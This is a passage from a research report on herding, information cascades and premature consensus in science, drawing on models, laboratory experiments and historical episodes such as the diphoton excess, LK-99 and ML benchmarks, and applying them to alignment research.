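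The model is pessimistic in some respects. Readers who knew how many unfavorable results were missing could correct for them. Nissen and colleagues also found far fewer false acceptances when unfavorable results became easier to publish as a claim gained support. This may well happen, since evidence against a popular view is more newsworthy. But they also make the optimistic assumption, at first, that researchers report their error rates honestly. If papers report a false positive rate of 5% when the true rate is 25%, false claims can become accepted facts even when researchers publish every result.

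Hiring by publication count can make tests weaker over time. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats. Careful work reduces false positives but takes longer, only positive results on new hypotheses get published, and laboratories with more publications are more likely to pass their methods on to new ones. Average effort fell steadily. In the model, one in ten new hypotheses is true, and laboratories start with enough care to keep the false positive rate at 5%. By the paper's formulas, a laboratory that cut its effort to the minimum would publish almost nine times as much, and the share of its positive findings that were false would rise from 36% to 88%.

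Replication slowed this decline but did not stop it. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, effort still fell to its minimum when half of all studies were replications and laboratories were fined 100 times the value of a finding that failed to replicate. Some careless laboratories escaped detection, and these had the most publications. Weak evidence can therefore result from how a field hires, as well as cause it to hire badly.

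### Sharing results and agreeing too early

Researchers who share all their results can still abandon the better option. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) describes four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment beats the old one at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials favor the old one, which happens 16% of the time if each trial has a 60% chance of favoring the better treatment. After everyone sees both results, even the most optimistic researcher puts the chance at 46%, so nobody tries the new treatment again. If she had seen only her own result, she would have put it at 56% and run another trial.

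The researchers in this example go wrong because they all react to the same bad luck at once, not because they infer anything from their colleagues' choices. Further work on the old treatment gives them no evidence about the new one. Zollman simulated small groups facing this problem and found that researchers who saw only their two neighbors' results settled on the better treatment more often than those who saw everyone's, but took much longer.

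*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that the advantage of limited communication depends on the problem being hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher runs 1,000 trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues varied these numbers. With ten researchers, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage was larger when researchers ran fewer trials per round and smaller in larger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, full communication led to the right answer 99.12% of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. Limited communication always led to the right answer, but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

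A single researcher's round of 1,000 trials points to the right answer about 53% of the time when the new treatment works 50.1% of the time, 74% when it works 51% and 94% when it works 52.5%. Premature agreement is therefore a worse problem when approaches are hard to tell apart, and it matters most in small groups with little data.

In these simulations, however, approaches are hard to tell apart only because they are almost equally good, so a group that wrongly settles on the old treatment loses just one success in a thousand. Two alignment approaches might give nearly identical results on present-day models but work very differently on powerful systems. Researchers would then agree too early just as often, but the mistake could do far more harm.

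These results don't imply that alignment researchers should share less. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to restrict the flow of data where data are scarce, and that groups can better avoid premature agreement by setting a minimum amount of evidence for dropping an approach, or by including people who keep testing options that look unpromising. In a 2010 version of Zollman's model, stubbornness also helps, because researchers with firm initial opinions keep pursuing different options for longer. But researchers who are both stubborn and poorly connected may never agree on the right answer. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a survey of such models and related experiments, Zollman (2025) concludes that there is no simple relationship between how connected a group is and how accurate its beliefs are.

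### How well the assumptions fit alignment

Alignment is a young field in which companies and philanthropic funders make many of the decisions that tenure committees make in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. The lack of tenure does not seriously weaken the comparison. Akerlof and Michaillat suggest that the same process could operate through junior hiring, grants and publication, because people who succeed at these often go on to judge others. A company researcher who later interviews applicants is one example.

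The model fits grants less well if the people who award them are not former recipients. A funder's views then don't shift as the field's composition changes, which removes the vicious circle but also keeps a growing minority from gaining influence. In the worked case, if a single funder made every decision and favored the worse approach, that approach would keep an advantage of 4.5 percentage points indefinitely. If the funder favored the better approach, that approach would have an advantage of 14.5 points. Because the result would depend on the funder's initial opinion, a second funder with different views would be valuable even if neither was better informed.

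The assumption that evaluators are a random sample of the field is also doubtful. Applicants can choose where to apply, and a group that follows a minority approach can hire its own students. If candidates in the worked case faced only evaluators from their own side, 73% of those from the better paradigm would succeed, compared with 71.5% of those from the worse one. The better paradigm would then grow slowly, however small it was. This protection would fail if the bias were above about 14%, because favoritism helps weak candidates succeed and the worse paradigm has more of them. The protection also requires each group to have its own money and posts.

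The assumption that researchers never switch methods is probably the least realistic one for alignment. People early in their careers have less invested in one method, and companies can reassign staff. Researchers should therefore find it easier to leave a mistaken approach when good evidence arrives, but they can also follow one another in ways the model excludes. Newcomers trained in other fields should also weaken the inheritance of paradigms, unless they choose topics based on where the jobs are.

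A young field's starting point matters more because the field is small. Among ten senior researchers, a critical share of 24% falls between two people and three. Akerlof and Michaillat's equations leave out chance, but in a group that small, one departure or one early grant could determine which approach survives.

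## Laboratory experiments on following others

Experiments can test some of these models' assumptions about how people treat each other's choices, because the experimenter knows the right answer and controls what each participant sees. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) set the pattern for most later work. Participants knew what two urns contained but not which one was in use. Each participant privately drew a ball from that urn. They then took turns publicly guessing which urn it was, and earned money for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses favored one urn.

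Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, reexamined 45 of these rounds, in which six people guessed and each private draw had a two-thirds chance of pointing to the right answer. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the rounds, compared with the 99% that the standard theory predicts. People whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time.

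### Less following than the theory predicts

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 experiments to measure how strong the evidence for following others must be before people do so. Someone who wants only to be right should abandon her own signal once the odds that it is wrong exceed 1 to 1. The average participant did so only when the odds exceeded 2 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants did not follow. In those situations, participants earned 53% of the possible payoffs on average, which Weizsäcker notes is only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

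Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, confirmed the bias against following others but found that it was smaller. Weizsäcker had estimated the precision of private signals from the data, although the participants knew the true figure. Sampling error in such estimates can make people with correct beliefs look reluctant to follow. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel used the true figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants. They found that participants became more likely to follow than not when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 61%, rather than 68%. Participants made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, and 92% of the time when they should have relied on themselves. Most of the missed chances to follow must have cost them little, since they still collected 87% of the best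 possible earnings in those situations.

By this report's own calculation, even the smaller bias would noticeably improve the field's choices in the worked example, where private signals have a precision of 0.6. Suppose researchers abandon their own signals only above the 61% threshold, and all know this. After two researchers have joined an approach, a third with an unfavorable signal puts the chance that her signal is wrong at 60%, so she stays away. A cascade then requires a lead of three choices instead of two, and it is correct 77% of the time instead of 63%. Weizsäcker's higher threshold gives the same result. The third researcher would be more likely to be right if she joined, but following her own signal helps everyone after her.

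Some people may deliberately follow their own signals instead of other people's guesses. March and Ziegelmeyer (2016), in *Altruistic Observational Learning*, had two groups guess side by side in each of nine sessions. Both groups saw the same earlier guesses, but only one group's guesses became public. That group stuck to their own signals more often than the other group when the advantage of following was fairly small, and equally often when it was large. Both groups faced the same problem, so mistakes in reasoning cannot explain the difference. March and Ziegelmeyer attribute it to altruism, because a guess based on one's own signal informs later participants.

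In a second experiment, participants also saw the private signals behind the public guesses after each round. The group whose guesses were public then relied on its own signals even more. Better feedback about how others decide seems to reduce herding, at least among people whose choices others will see. Alignment researchers' choices are visible too, but a researcher who relies on their own judgment may risk a year's work, whereas a participant risked only one euro on a guess.

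### Cascades that break and form again

March and Ziegelmeyer point out that two-thirds of the decisions in Weizsäcker's data come from sequences of at most six people, which are too short to show how long cascades last. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA, who earned $1.00 for a correct guess and $0.10 for a wrong one. A first cascade formed and lasted to the end in only 25 of 322 sequences. Under the standard theory, this should have happened in virtually all of them, and the average cascade should have lasted about 17 choices in the sequences of 20 and 37 in the sequences of 40.

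| Precision of private signals | People in each sequence | Cascades per sequence | Average length in choices | Broken wrong cascades that gave way to a correct one | Broken correct cascades that gave way to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 20 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 23% | 7% |
| 0.56 | 40 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 11% | 6% |
| 0.67 | 20 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 31% | 9% |
| 0.67 | 40 | 3.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 1% |

Breaks were informative, because 84% of the people who broke a cascade had a private signal against it. Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make random errors, but seldom large ones, and everyone allows for this. Going against a cascade is a smaller error for someone whose own signal contradicts it, so others can learn something from her departure. In this model, the public belief eventually converges on the truth. The model also predicts, unlike the standard one, that cascades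 become less likely to break the longer they last.

Weaker private signals made cascades shorter. In sequences of 40 choices, the average cascade lasted 2.0 choices when signal precision was 0.56 and 7.8 when it was 0.67. In another session, with a precision of 0.75 and sequences of 20, 28 of the 30 sequences had a single cascade that never broke.

Weak signals made mistakes harder to correct. In the 40-person sequences with weak signals, 89% of the wrong cascades that broke were followed by another cascade on the same wrong answer. In a research field with weak private evidence, people might also leave a mistaken approach often, only for most of the field to return to it soon after. Goeree and colleagues revealed the right answer only after each sequence had ended, so their results do not show how public reports about outcomes would have changed this.

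### Counting the same evidence twice

People can give too little weight to others' choices overall and still misread the choices they use. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, recruited 1,040 people online and arranged them in sequences of 40. Each person had a 25% chance of seeing each earlier guess in half of the sequences and a 75% chance in the other half. People using only their private signals would have been right 69% of the time. The last eight people in each sequence beat this rate by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the 25% sequences, but by only 4.1 points in the 75% sequences.

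Dasaratha and He attribute the difference to people treating earlier guesses as independent when many of them were based on the same first few. Seeing more guesses makes this error worse. They calculated that fully rational people in the last eight places would have been right at least 96.8% of the time if they saw three-quarters of the earlier guesses. In a further experiment, the first 32 people saw nobody else's guesses, so their guesses were independent. The last eight were right 72.5% of the time when they saw more guesses and 68.2% when they saw fewer.

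In Bohren's model, this error could make a cascade self-reinforcing. Dasaratha and He gave participants no feedback on their accuracy until the end, so nobody could learn from experience that a large majority was a poor guide. They did not run a version with feedback, so the experiment cannot show whether feedback would have corrected the error. Alignment researchers who see many colleagues working on a topic may likewise overestimate how many of them chose it independently.

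### Ratings that arrive only when people buy

Conlon and colleagues tested the prediction that noisy ratings can make cascades worse. Undergraduates at Ohio State University, in groups of eight or nine, took turns to buy or pass on a product of unknown quality. Buyers gained 20 points if the quality was high and lost 20 if it was low, and luck could add or subtract another 30. Those who passed gained nothing. Each person had a private signal that was correct about 56% of the time. Participants saw only earlier choices in four sessions, and in six others they also saw an automatic rating from every buyer, which was positive if the buyer had gained points overall. Because of luck, ratings matched the true quality only about 57% of the time.

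The predicted harm arises when a good product has an unlucky start. Suppose the first person buys and leaves a bad rating, and the second has an unfavorable signal and passes. Their choices cancel out, leaving the bad rating, which slightly outweighs any single private signal. Everyone else should therefore pass, so no more ratings arrive.

People formed buying cascades more often than passing ones. Without ratings, there were 0.82 buying cascades per round and 0.22 passing ones, although the theory predicts equal numbers. With ratings, there were 1.03 and 0.40. When quality was low, more than half of all herds were on the wrong choice, with or without ratings. When quality was high, ratings did not detectably change the share of herds that wrongly passed, and those herds rarely lasted more than three choices.

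Conlon and colleagues estimated that, in the sessions without ratings, participants bought as if their belief in the product were 8 percentage points higher than it really was. In the sessions with ratings, the difference was 5 points. The predicted trap depends on much smaller margins. In the example above, a third person with a favorable signal should put the chance of high quality at 48.4% and pass. An extra 5 points would lead her to buy and leave another rating.

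The cause of this bias is unclear. Participants may have enjoyed small gambles, found passing dull, or seen a payoff of zero as a loss. They might also have bought to leave ratings for others, but the bias was stronger without ratings. A taste for trying things could similarly keep some researchers working on a neglected approach. However, a researcher who passes on one approach usually works on another, so a dislike of inactivity would not favor the neglected one. Conlon and colleagues note that earlier cascade experiments, in which both options were risky, had not found this bias.

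Ratings seemed to shorten buying cascades from an average of 3.22 choices to 2.24, partly because Conlon and colleagues counted a cascade as over once bad ratings meant that people should consult their own signals again, even if everyone went on buying. Unbroken runs of purchases shortened only from 2.93 to 2.71 choices, which could easily be chance. The groups were also almost too small to show a correction, because when quality is low and ratings are this imprecise, it takes an average of seven purchases for bad ratings to outnumber good ones by one.

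### False popularity in a music market

Listeners can judge a song much more easily than Conlon's participants could judge their product. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, ran an online market where 12,207 participants could listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. After real download counts had built up, they inverted the counts for some of the later participants, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. From then on, these participants' downloads added to the displayed counts.

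For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered their popularity in the long run. The inversion also weakened the relationship between a song's popularity and its appeal, which Salganik and Watts measured by its downloads among people who could not see download counts. Participants in the inverted markets downloaded fewer songs overall.

Listening to the songs therefore corrected the false ranking only where the difference in quality was large. Correction should be harder in alignment, because nobody can find out in a few minutes whether an approach will work on a powerful system. A low count could also keep a good song from recovering, because listeners could judge only the songs they chose to play. A good alignment approach with few researchers has the same difficulty.

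### Delayed feedback and expert judgment

In cascade experiments, the experimenter fixes the precision of private signals. But alignment researchers' private evidence depends partly on their own judgment, which they can improve only if they find out when they were wrong. *Dynamic Decision Making* (Brehmer, 1992) reviewed experiments on a different kind of task, in which participants acted as fire chiefs and sent crews to simulated forest fires. Participants lost more forest when the crews' reports reached them late, and they did little to compensate for the delay.

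In *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, Diehl and Sterman (1995) asked participants to manage a simulated firm's inventory while sales varied unpredictably. Participants did much worse when their decisions took longer to have an effect, and when those decisions had stronger side effects on later sales. Controlling a system from moment to moment is quite different from choosing a research topic, but the delays in the experiment were far shorter than those in research.

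In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when people can trust experts' intuitions. Kahneman was known for studying errors of intuition and Klein for studying the skill of professionals such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and people must have enough practice to learn those cues, with prompt and clear feedback. Firefighting and much of medicine offer reliable cues, but forecasting individual share prices or distant political events does not. Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of their intuitions even when these conditions do not hold.

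An expert can be skilled at some parts of a job and not others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Alignment researchers quickly learn whether a method changes the behavior of a present-day model, so they may develop good intuitions about that. If they rarely learn whether approaches work on powerful systems, long experience may do little to improve their judgment of that. Their private signals would then stay weak, and they might not realize it.

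The standard cascade model can illustrate how this would affect herding. Suppose private signals are right 55% of the time, and good feedback would have raised that to 75%. The chance that a cascade is correct is then 57% instead of 81%. Suppose also that the approach does not work and that public reports about it are right 52% of the time. If everyone knows how weak the private signals are, ending the cascade takes 25 reports on average. But if researchers wrongly believe that their own and one another's signals are right 75% of the time, they treat the first two people to join as strong evidence, and ending the cascade takes 125 reports on average. Missing feedback could therefore prolong herding mainly because researchers don't realize how poor everyone's judgment is.

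### From an hour's task to a research career

Laboratory cascades can show how people behave when others' choices matter only as information. Participants gained nothing by agreeing with the majority, and they often broke away after a few choices. Information alone would therefore be unlikely to explain an alignment topic staying popular through hundreds of choices. This evidence is limited because going against the majority cost the students in Goeree and colleagues' experiment at most 90 cents, while a researcher who does so may have to learn new methods and find a new employer.

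Unlike researchers, participants in the urn experiments also knew that there were exactly two possible answers, how precise everyone's signals were, and that they would soon see the right answer. Over many rounds, they could learn how far to trust the people who chose before them. Someone choosing an alignment approach has to guess how good her colleagues' evidence is, and may never find out whether she guessed correctly. But researchers can question their colleagues and read their arguments, while most experimenters forbid participants to talk.

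None of these cascade experiments varied how late evidence about outcomes arrived. The idea that delay prolongs herding therefore depends on combining mathematical models with experiments in which people managed fires or inventories on their own. Experimenters could test the idea directly without much difficulty by repeating the ratings experiment with two risky products and much longer sequences, showing some groups each rating immediately and others only after ten more people had chosen.

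## Fields where outcomes arrive quickly and fields where they do not

Historical cases can partly fill the gap left by the laboratory experiments, because researchers in some fields learn within weeks whether a popular idea was right, while those in others wait decades. In each case below, many people adopted a claim that proved false or a treatment that proved no better than its alternatives.

| Episode | Began | Size | Decisive evidence | Wait for that evidence |
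|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster-than-light neutrinos (OPERA experiment) | September 2011 | over 200 papers | discovery of an experimental error | about 190 days |
| Gravitational waves from the early universe (BICEP2 telescope) | March 2014 | over 800 papers | joint analysis of cosmic dust | about 320 days |
| 750 GeV diphoton excess | December 2015 | about 500 papers | new collision data | 234 days |
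| LK-99 superconductor | July 2023 | more than a dozen laboratories | tests of impurities and pure crystals | about 3 weeks |
| Radical mastectomy | 1882 | about 500,000 women | randomized trial | over 90 years |
| Marrow transplants for breast cancer | late 1980s | over 30,000 women | randomized trials | about 10 years |

### The diphoton excess

On December 15, 2015, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, reported more pairs of photons than expected at a combined energy of 750 gigaelectronvolts. The excess could have been the first sign of a particle outside the Standard Model, the established theory of fundamental particles. Strumia (2016) counted 10 papers about it by the next day, 101 by Christmas and 263 by March 1. Buckley (2016) found more than 350 papers with "diphoton" or "750" in the title, but thought the total about the excess was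 probably over 500.

According to Resonaances' *After the hangover* (2016), a blog post by a particle theorist, the combined data from both experiments showed an excess that chance would produce at that energy only once in 100,000 tries. But physicists at the collider look in many places, which makes a chance excess somewhere more likely. When ATLAS, one of the experiments, accounted for all the energies at which its own data could have shown a bump, the probability of a fluke rose to a few percent.

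The next batch of data was almost certain to settle the question. Physicists measure the strength of an excess in sigma, and this one was at about 4. As a commenter on the Resonaances post explained, a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, while a fluke shrinks by the same factor. With nearly five times as much data in total, a real particle should have reached about 9 sigma and a fluke should have fallen below 2. *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016) reported that the excess had disappeared in the results presented at a Chicago conference on August 5.

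Physicists could write about the particle without believing in it. CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016), an account of the same conference, reports that everyone felt in their hearts that the bump was a fluctuation but secretly hoped it wasn't. Fitting a model to the data was trivial, according to Resonaances. A theorist who gave the particle a one-in-twenty chance could therefore sensibly spend a few weeks on it, because an early paper on a real discovery would be worth far more than an ordinary one. In the standard cascade model, people join only if they think an option is at least 50% likely to be right. Joining this rush required much less confidence, so the 500 papers don't show that the physicists who wrote them believed in the particle.

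Quick feedback may even have made the rush larger. Another commenter pointed out that everyone knew better data would arrive within months. Theorists who waited for it would have lost citations and the small chance of having predicted a discovery, even though waiting would not have harmed science.

Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modeled rushes of this kind. He assumed that interest in an announcement and the supply of unused ideas about it both decline from the first day. In one version, the expected number of new papers per day falls exponentially, so the total after T days is

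N(T) = A(1 − e^(−BT))

where A is the eventual total and B is the rate at which interest fades. In the other version, papers per day fall in proportion to 1/t, and the total keeps growing slowly. Each version has only two adjustable numbers, and each fits nine episodes in particle physics fairly well.

Neither version allows for papers attracting more papers. Backović thought this happens but seldom lasts long. Strumia's counts are consistent with that view. They imply about 10 new papers a day between December 16 and 25, 2.4 a day in January and 1.8 a day in February. If theorists had mainly been copying one another, the rate would probably have climbed for a while as more of them joined in. The diphoton rush looks more like hundreds of people reacting to the same news, which makes it a herd but probably not a cascade.

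More news could revive interest in the excess. From the first 50 days of data, Backović predicted 271 papers by June 1, give or take 33, and 304 by September 1 if nothing new was announced. On May 10, he wrote on a web page hosted by his institute, CP3 (2016), that the forecast was failing because of information presented at the Moriond physics conference. That information had made the excess easier to reconcile with older data.

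### LK-99

In July 2023, a South Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. No known material does this, and one that did could transform electrical engineering. The recipe was simple enough for many laboratories to try within days. Some laboratories reported that small fragments partly levitated over a magnet, as a superconductor might, while others found nothing unusual.

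By mid-August, researchers had explained most of the original observations. Samples contained copper sulfide, an impurity whose resistance drops sharply near the temperature where the Korean team had seen a drop. Ordinary magnetism could account for the partial levitation. A team at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart grew crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators. Most laboratories then lost interest, though some members of the original team kept defending the claim.

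People who joined the LK-99 crowd usually made the material and measured it, which produced evidence about whether the claim was true. The diphoton theorists could not test whether the particle existed, so they relied on an experiment that would have continued without them. A crowd can therefore correct itself quickly either by testing the idea or by waiting for someone else's test. Alignment researchers can run their own tests, but only on present-day models.

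### Cancer treatments that spread before the trials

In 1882, the American surgeon William Halsted began treating breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles beneath it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. He reported in 1894 that the cancer had returned to the operated area in only 3 of 50 patients, far fewer than other surgeons were reporting. Surgeons could see these recurrences fairly soon. But a patient without one could still die years later from cancer that had already spread elsewhere, and Halsted's figures did not show that his operation prevented such deaths.

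Radical mastectomy remained the standard treatment for breast cancer in the United States for most of a century. Because nearly all patients had the same operation, American surgeons had few patients treated differently to compare them with. Some surgeons used smaller operations and reported similar survival, but defenders of the radical operation could reply that those patients had been less ill before surgery. A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance determines which treatment each patient gets. Bernard Fisher and his colleagues began one in 1971 with about 1,700 women. They found no survival advantage for radical mastectomy in their first report, in 1977, or in their 25-year follow-up.

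American surgeons had largely abandoned the operation by the end of the 1970s, before the trial's ten-year results appeared. Most switched first to a modified version that spared the chest muscles. A field can therefore start to abandon a mistaken approach before the evidence is conclusive, at least when it can move in small steps.

The second treatment spread faster. In the late 1980s, oncologists began giving women with breast cancer chemotherapy doses high enough to destroy their bone marrow, then restoring the marrow with cells collected beforehand. Early studies without randomized comparison groups found that tumors responded unusually well. But doctors chose patients who were fit enough to survive the treatment, and such patients would have lived longer than average anyway. Repeating these studies didn't help much because they all selected patients this way.

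Patients with few other options wanted the treatment, and hospitals earned money from it. Some American insurers refused to pay because they considered it experimental. In 1993, a California jury awarded $89 million against an insurer that had refused to cover one woman's transplant. After that, insurers found it harder to refuse coverage.

The popularity of transplants delayed the evidence against them. Women who could get a transplant from their own doctor had little reason to join a trial that might assign them to ordinary chemotherapy. One American trial took about seven years to enroll 553 women with advanced cancer and randomized only 199 of them. After three years, 32% of those assigned to transplants were alive, compared with 38% of those assigned to chemotherapy, a difference that could easily be chance. The cascade models described earlier omit this effect because they assume that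 people who join an approach either produce evidence about it or leave the flow of evidence unchanged. Here, transplants given outside trials reduced the number of patients available to produce evidence.

Researchers presented the results of five randomized trials of a breast cancer treatment at a conference in May 1999. Four showed no survival advantage. The fifth, from South Africa, showed a large one, but auditors who visited the hospital in early 2000 found that the lead investigator had misrepresented the study. Most doctors stopped offering the treatment within about two years.

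In these episodes, decisive evidence took from weeks to almost a century to arrive, but people left the herd fairly soon after it did. Transplant doctors gave up an established and profitable treatment in a small fraction of the time it had taken to test it. This supports the idea that slow feedback prolongs herding mainly by delaying the point at which people have good reason to leave. The pattern is not universal, since Akerlof and Michaillat recount that doctors kept bleeding pneumonia patients for decades after Pierre Louis published evidence against the practice.

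### The amyloid hypothesis

An idea can dominate a field for decades without proof and still turn out to be partly right. According to the amyloid hypothesis, Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid-beta builds up in the brain. John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the hypothesis in an influential 1992 article, and the hypothesis guided much of the search for treatments over the next thirty years. Critics have long argued that its supporters' influence over grants and journals kept other explanations from being considered fairly.

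Many Alzheimer's drugs aimed at amyloid failed to slow patients' decline. Each failure could mean that amyloid does not drive the disease, that the drug removed too little of it, or that patients received the drug too late. The trials measured the drugs' effects well, but they were an imprecise test of whether amyloid drives the disease.

Two later drugs, which removed much more amyloid, had modest benefits. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, reported in 2022, patients taking lecanemab declined 27% less over 18 months than those taking a placebo, a difference of 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. A 2023 trial of donanemab in 1,736 people found a 29% smaller decline on the same scale. Doctors disagree about whether patients or their families would notice differences this small, and both drugs can cause swelling or bleeding in the brain. In 2025, researchers following people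 with an inherited form of Alzheimer's reported that removing amyloid for years before symptoms began might delay them, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

Removing amyloid appears to do some good, so it would now be too harsh to call amyloid research a clear example of a failed herd, as an observer could have in 2018. However, the trials don't show that the field divided its effort well, because they provide little evidence about explanations of Alzheimer's that received less money. One of those might have led to a better treatment sooner.

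### Benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning researchers get feedback faster than doctors or particle physicists, but have still converged strongly on one method. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) traced this history through interviews, archives and publication counts. They attribute much of the convergence to benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a task, a shared dataset and a score, so researchers can compare a new method with its rivals as soon as they have run it.

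Early artificial intelligence research had little feedback of this kind. Koch and Peterson write that until the late 1980s, funders gave researchers large grants with little oversight, and the field split into rival camps that could not settle their disputes. Scarce evidence of success therefore led to several competing groups rather than one herd. Investors did herd into one approach, the expert system, which draws conclusions from rules that people enter by hand. By 1984, leading researchers were warning the public about its limits, but investment had already surged. The field lost much of its funding in the collapse that followed.

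Speech recognition was the first area to change. In 1985, Allen Sears of DARPA, the US military's research agency, proposed giving grants to whichever team's program transcribed unfamiliar recordings most accurately. The first contest, in 1987, compared a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University with a statistical method called a hidden Markov model. The statistical method won narrowly, then won decisively the next year, when five more teams took part. The two contests did more than years of argument to settle the dispute in favor of statistical models, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" since the 1960s.

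Benchmarks then coexisted with a variety of methods for about 25 years. Koch and Peterson found that decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at times in the 1990s and 2000s. These methods were about equally accurate, and reviewers also cared about other qualities, such as how much data a method needed. Fast feedback alone therefore does not produce convergence, and it has much less effect when the leading methods score about the same.

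In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by more than ten percentage points. Research on neural networks grew very rapidly from 2013. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which appears to be a later version of Koch and Peterson's paper, describes how benchmarks and large neural networks then reinforced each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. These networks were also hard to understand, which made slower forms of assessment such as peer review more difficult and left the field more dependent on benchmarks.

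Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also discouraged exploration. If a paper needs a record score to get into a leading journal or conference, the safest plan is to slightly improve the method that holds the record. A new method has to compete from the start with one that thousands of people have refined.

In Koch and Peterson's data, which run to 2018, the number of papers on methods other than neural networks stayed roughly constant while the field as a whole grew. Those methods' share of the field shrank, probably because most newcomers chose neural networks. This kind of convergence doesn't require anyone to abandon a topic. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI evaluation, seems to exaggerate the decline when it describes the other methods as having rapidly faded away.

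Fast feedback made the field more uniform but also easier to correct. Hidden Markov models in 1988 and AlexNet in 2012 each overtook a more popular approach within about a year of winning a contest. A surgeon with a better alternative to radical mastectomy could not have displaced it that quickly. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) emphasizes a related advantage, that people anywhere can improve on existing work when data, code and scores are all public. The paper credits this with decades of progress in areas such as speech recognition and protein folding.

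However, benchmarks were slow to reveal what neural networks could do. AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. It needed graphics processors and 1.3 million labeled images that earlier researchers did not have. By the early 2000s, neural networks had fallen out of favor because they were hard to train. Contest results promptly and accurately showed how well the networks worked at the time, but were a poor guide to how well they would work at a larger scale. Alignment researchers have the same problem when they use present-day models to judge approaches meant for more powerful ones.

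### What else differs between the cases

People remember most of these episodes because they ended badly, but joining early was a reasonable bet in both of the ones that failed. Tommaso Dorigo, a member of CMS, the other experiment that saw the diphoton excess, told Commissariat that an early signal of the Higgs boson in 2011 had looked similar. More data turned that signal into a discovery. Marrow transplants had already cured some patients with leukemia when oncologists tried them on breast cancer. People don't usually call it herding when such bets succeed. A fairer comparison would list the most popular topics in several fields at a fixed date and then track how each one turned out.

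Fields also differed in how hard it was to abandon an approach. A particle theorist could apply a familiar kind of model to the diphoton excess, publish, and return to other work in August. Surgeons had spent years learning to operate, and hospitals lost income if they closed their transplant units. Because feedback was also slower in medicine than in theoretical physics, comparing the two fields cannot show whether slow feedback or the difficulty of switching mattered more. Funding is a similar confound in machine learning. Koch and Peterson report that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI in 2022, compared with just over $6 billion by the US government. Industry researchers told them that large companies preferred scaling up existing methods to riskier exploration.

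Comparing episodes within one field removes some of these differences. Backović describes three of his nine episodes as refuted: OPERA, BICEP2 and an apparent excess at the American laboratory Fermilab. This report's own calculation from his exponential curves shows that the number of new papers per day halved every 56 days for OPERA, 96 days for the Fermilab excess and 140 days for BICEP2. For five other episodes, where he mentions no refutation, it halved every 405 to 935 days. The ninth, the diphoton excess, was still under way. Interest therefore faded several times faster when a clear negative result arrived, among people with similar careers and similar difficulty switching topics.

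The refutations probably don't explain all of this difference. By the same curves, most of the OPERA and BICEP2 papers appeared before the refutations. The curve Backović fitted only to papers from before BICEP2's refutation implied a halving time of 118 days, so interest may already have been falling quickly. He also found that exponential curves fitted to part of an episode level off too early, which would make this figure too low. Interest in unparticles, a theoretical proposal and one of the slower episodes, halved about every 640 days, although he reports no result that refuted it. Researchers can also leave a topic because they have run out of things to write about it.

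### Consensus across the sciences

*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) found signs of less consensus in the sciences where ideas are harder to test, the opposite of what one might expect if scarce feedback generally made whole fields more uniform. The study examined nearly 29,000 papers published at about the same time in 12 disciplines, using indirect signs of consensus such as how many references papers had in common. Papers in the physical sciences tended to share many references with a few other papers, while those in the social sciences shared references more loosely with a larger number of papers. Biology was usually in between. Fanelli and Glänzel think the most likely reason is that more complex subjects are harder to study and so harder to agree about.

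Early artificial intelligence researchers had little feedback and formed rival camps. People within each camp may still have followed one another closely. This history suggests that scarce evidence can divide a field into several herds, each with its own standards of success.

The study is a limited test of feedback. Some of its signs of consensus could reflect funding or writing habits, and a field's complexity is not the same as how long its outcomes take to arrive. Astronomers, for example, often cannot run experiments but can measure many things precisely. Fanelli and Glänzel acknowledge that shared references cannot show whether researchers agree because of the evidence or because of social pressure.

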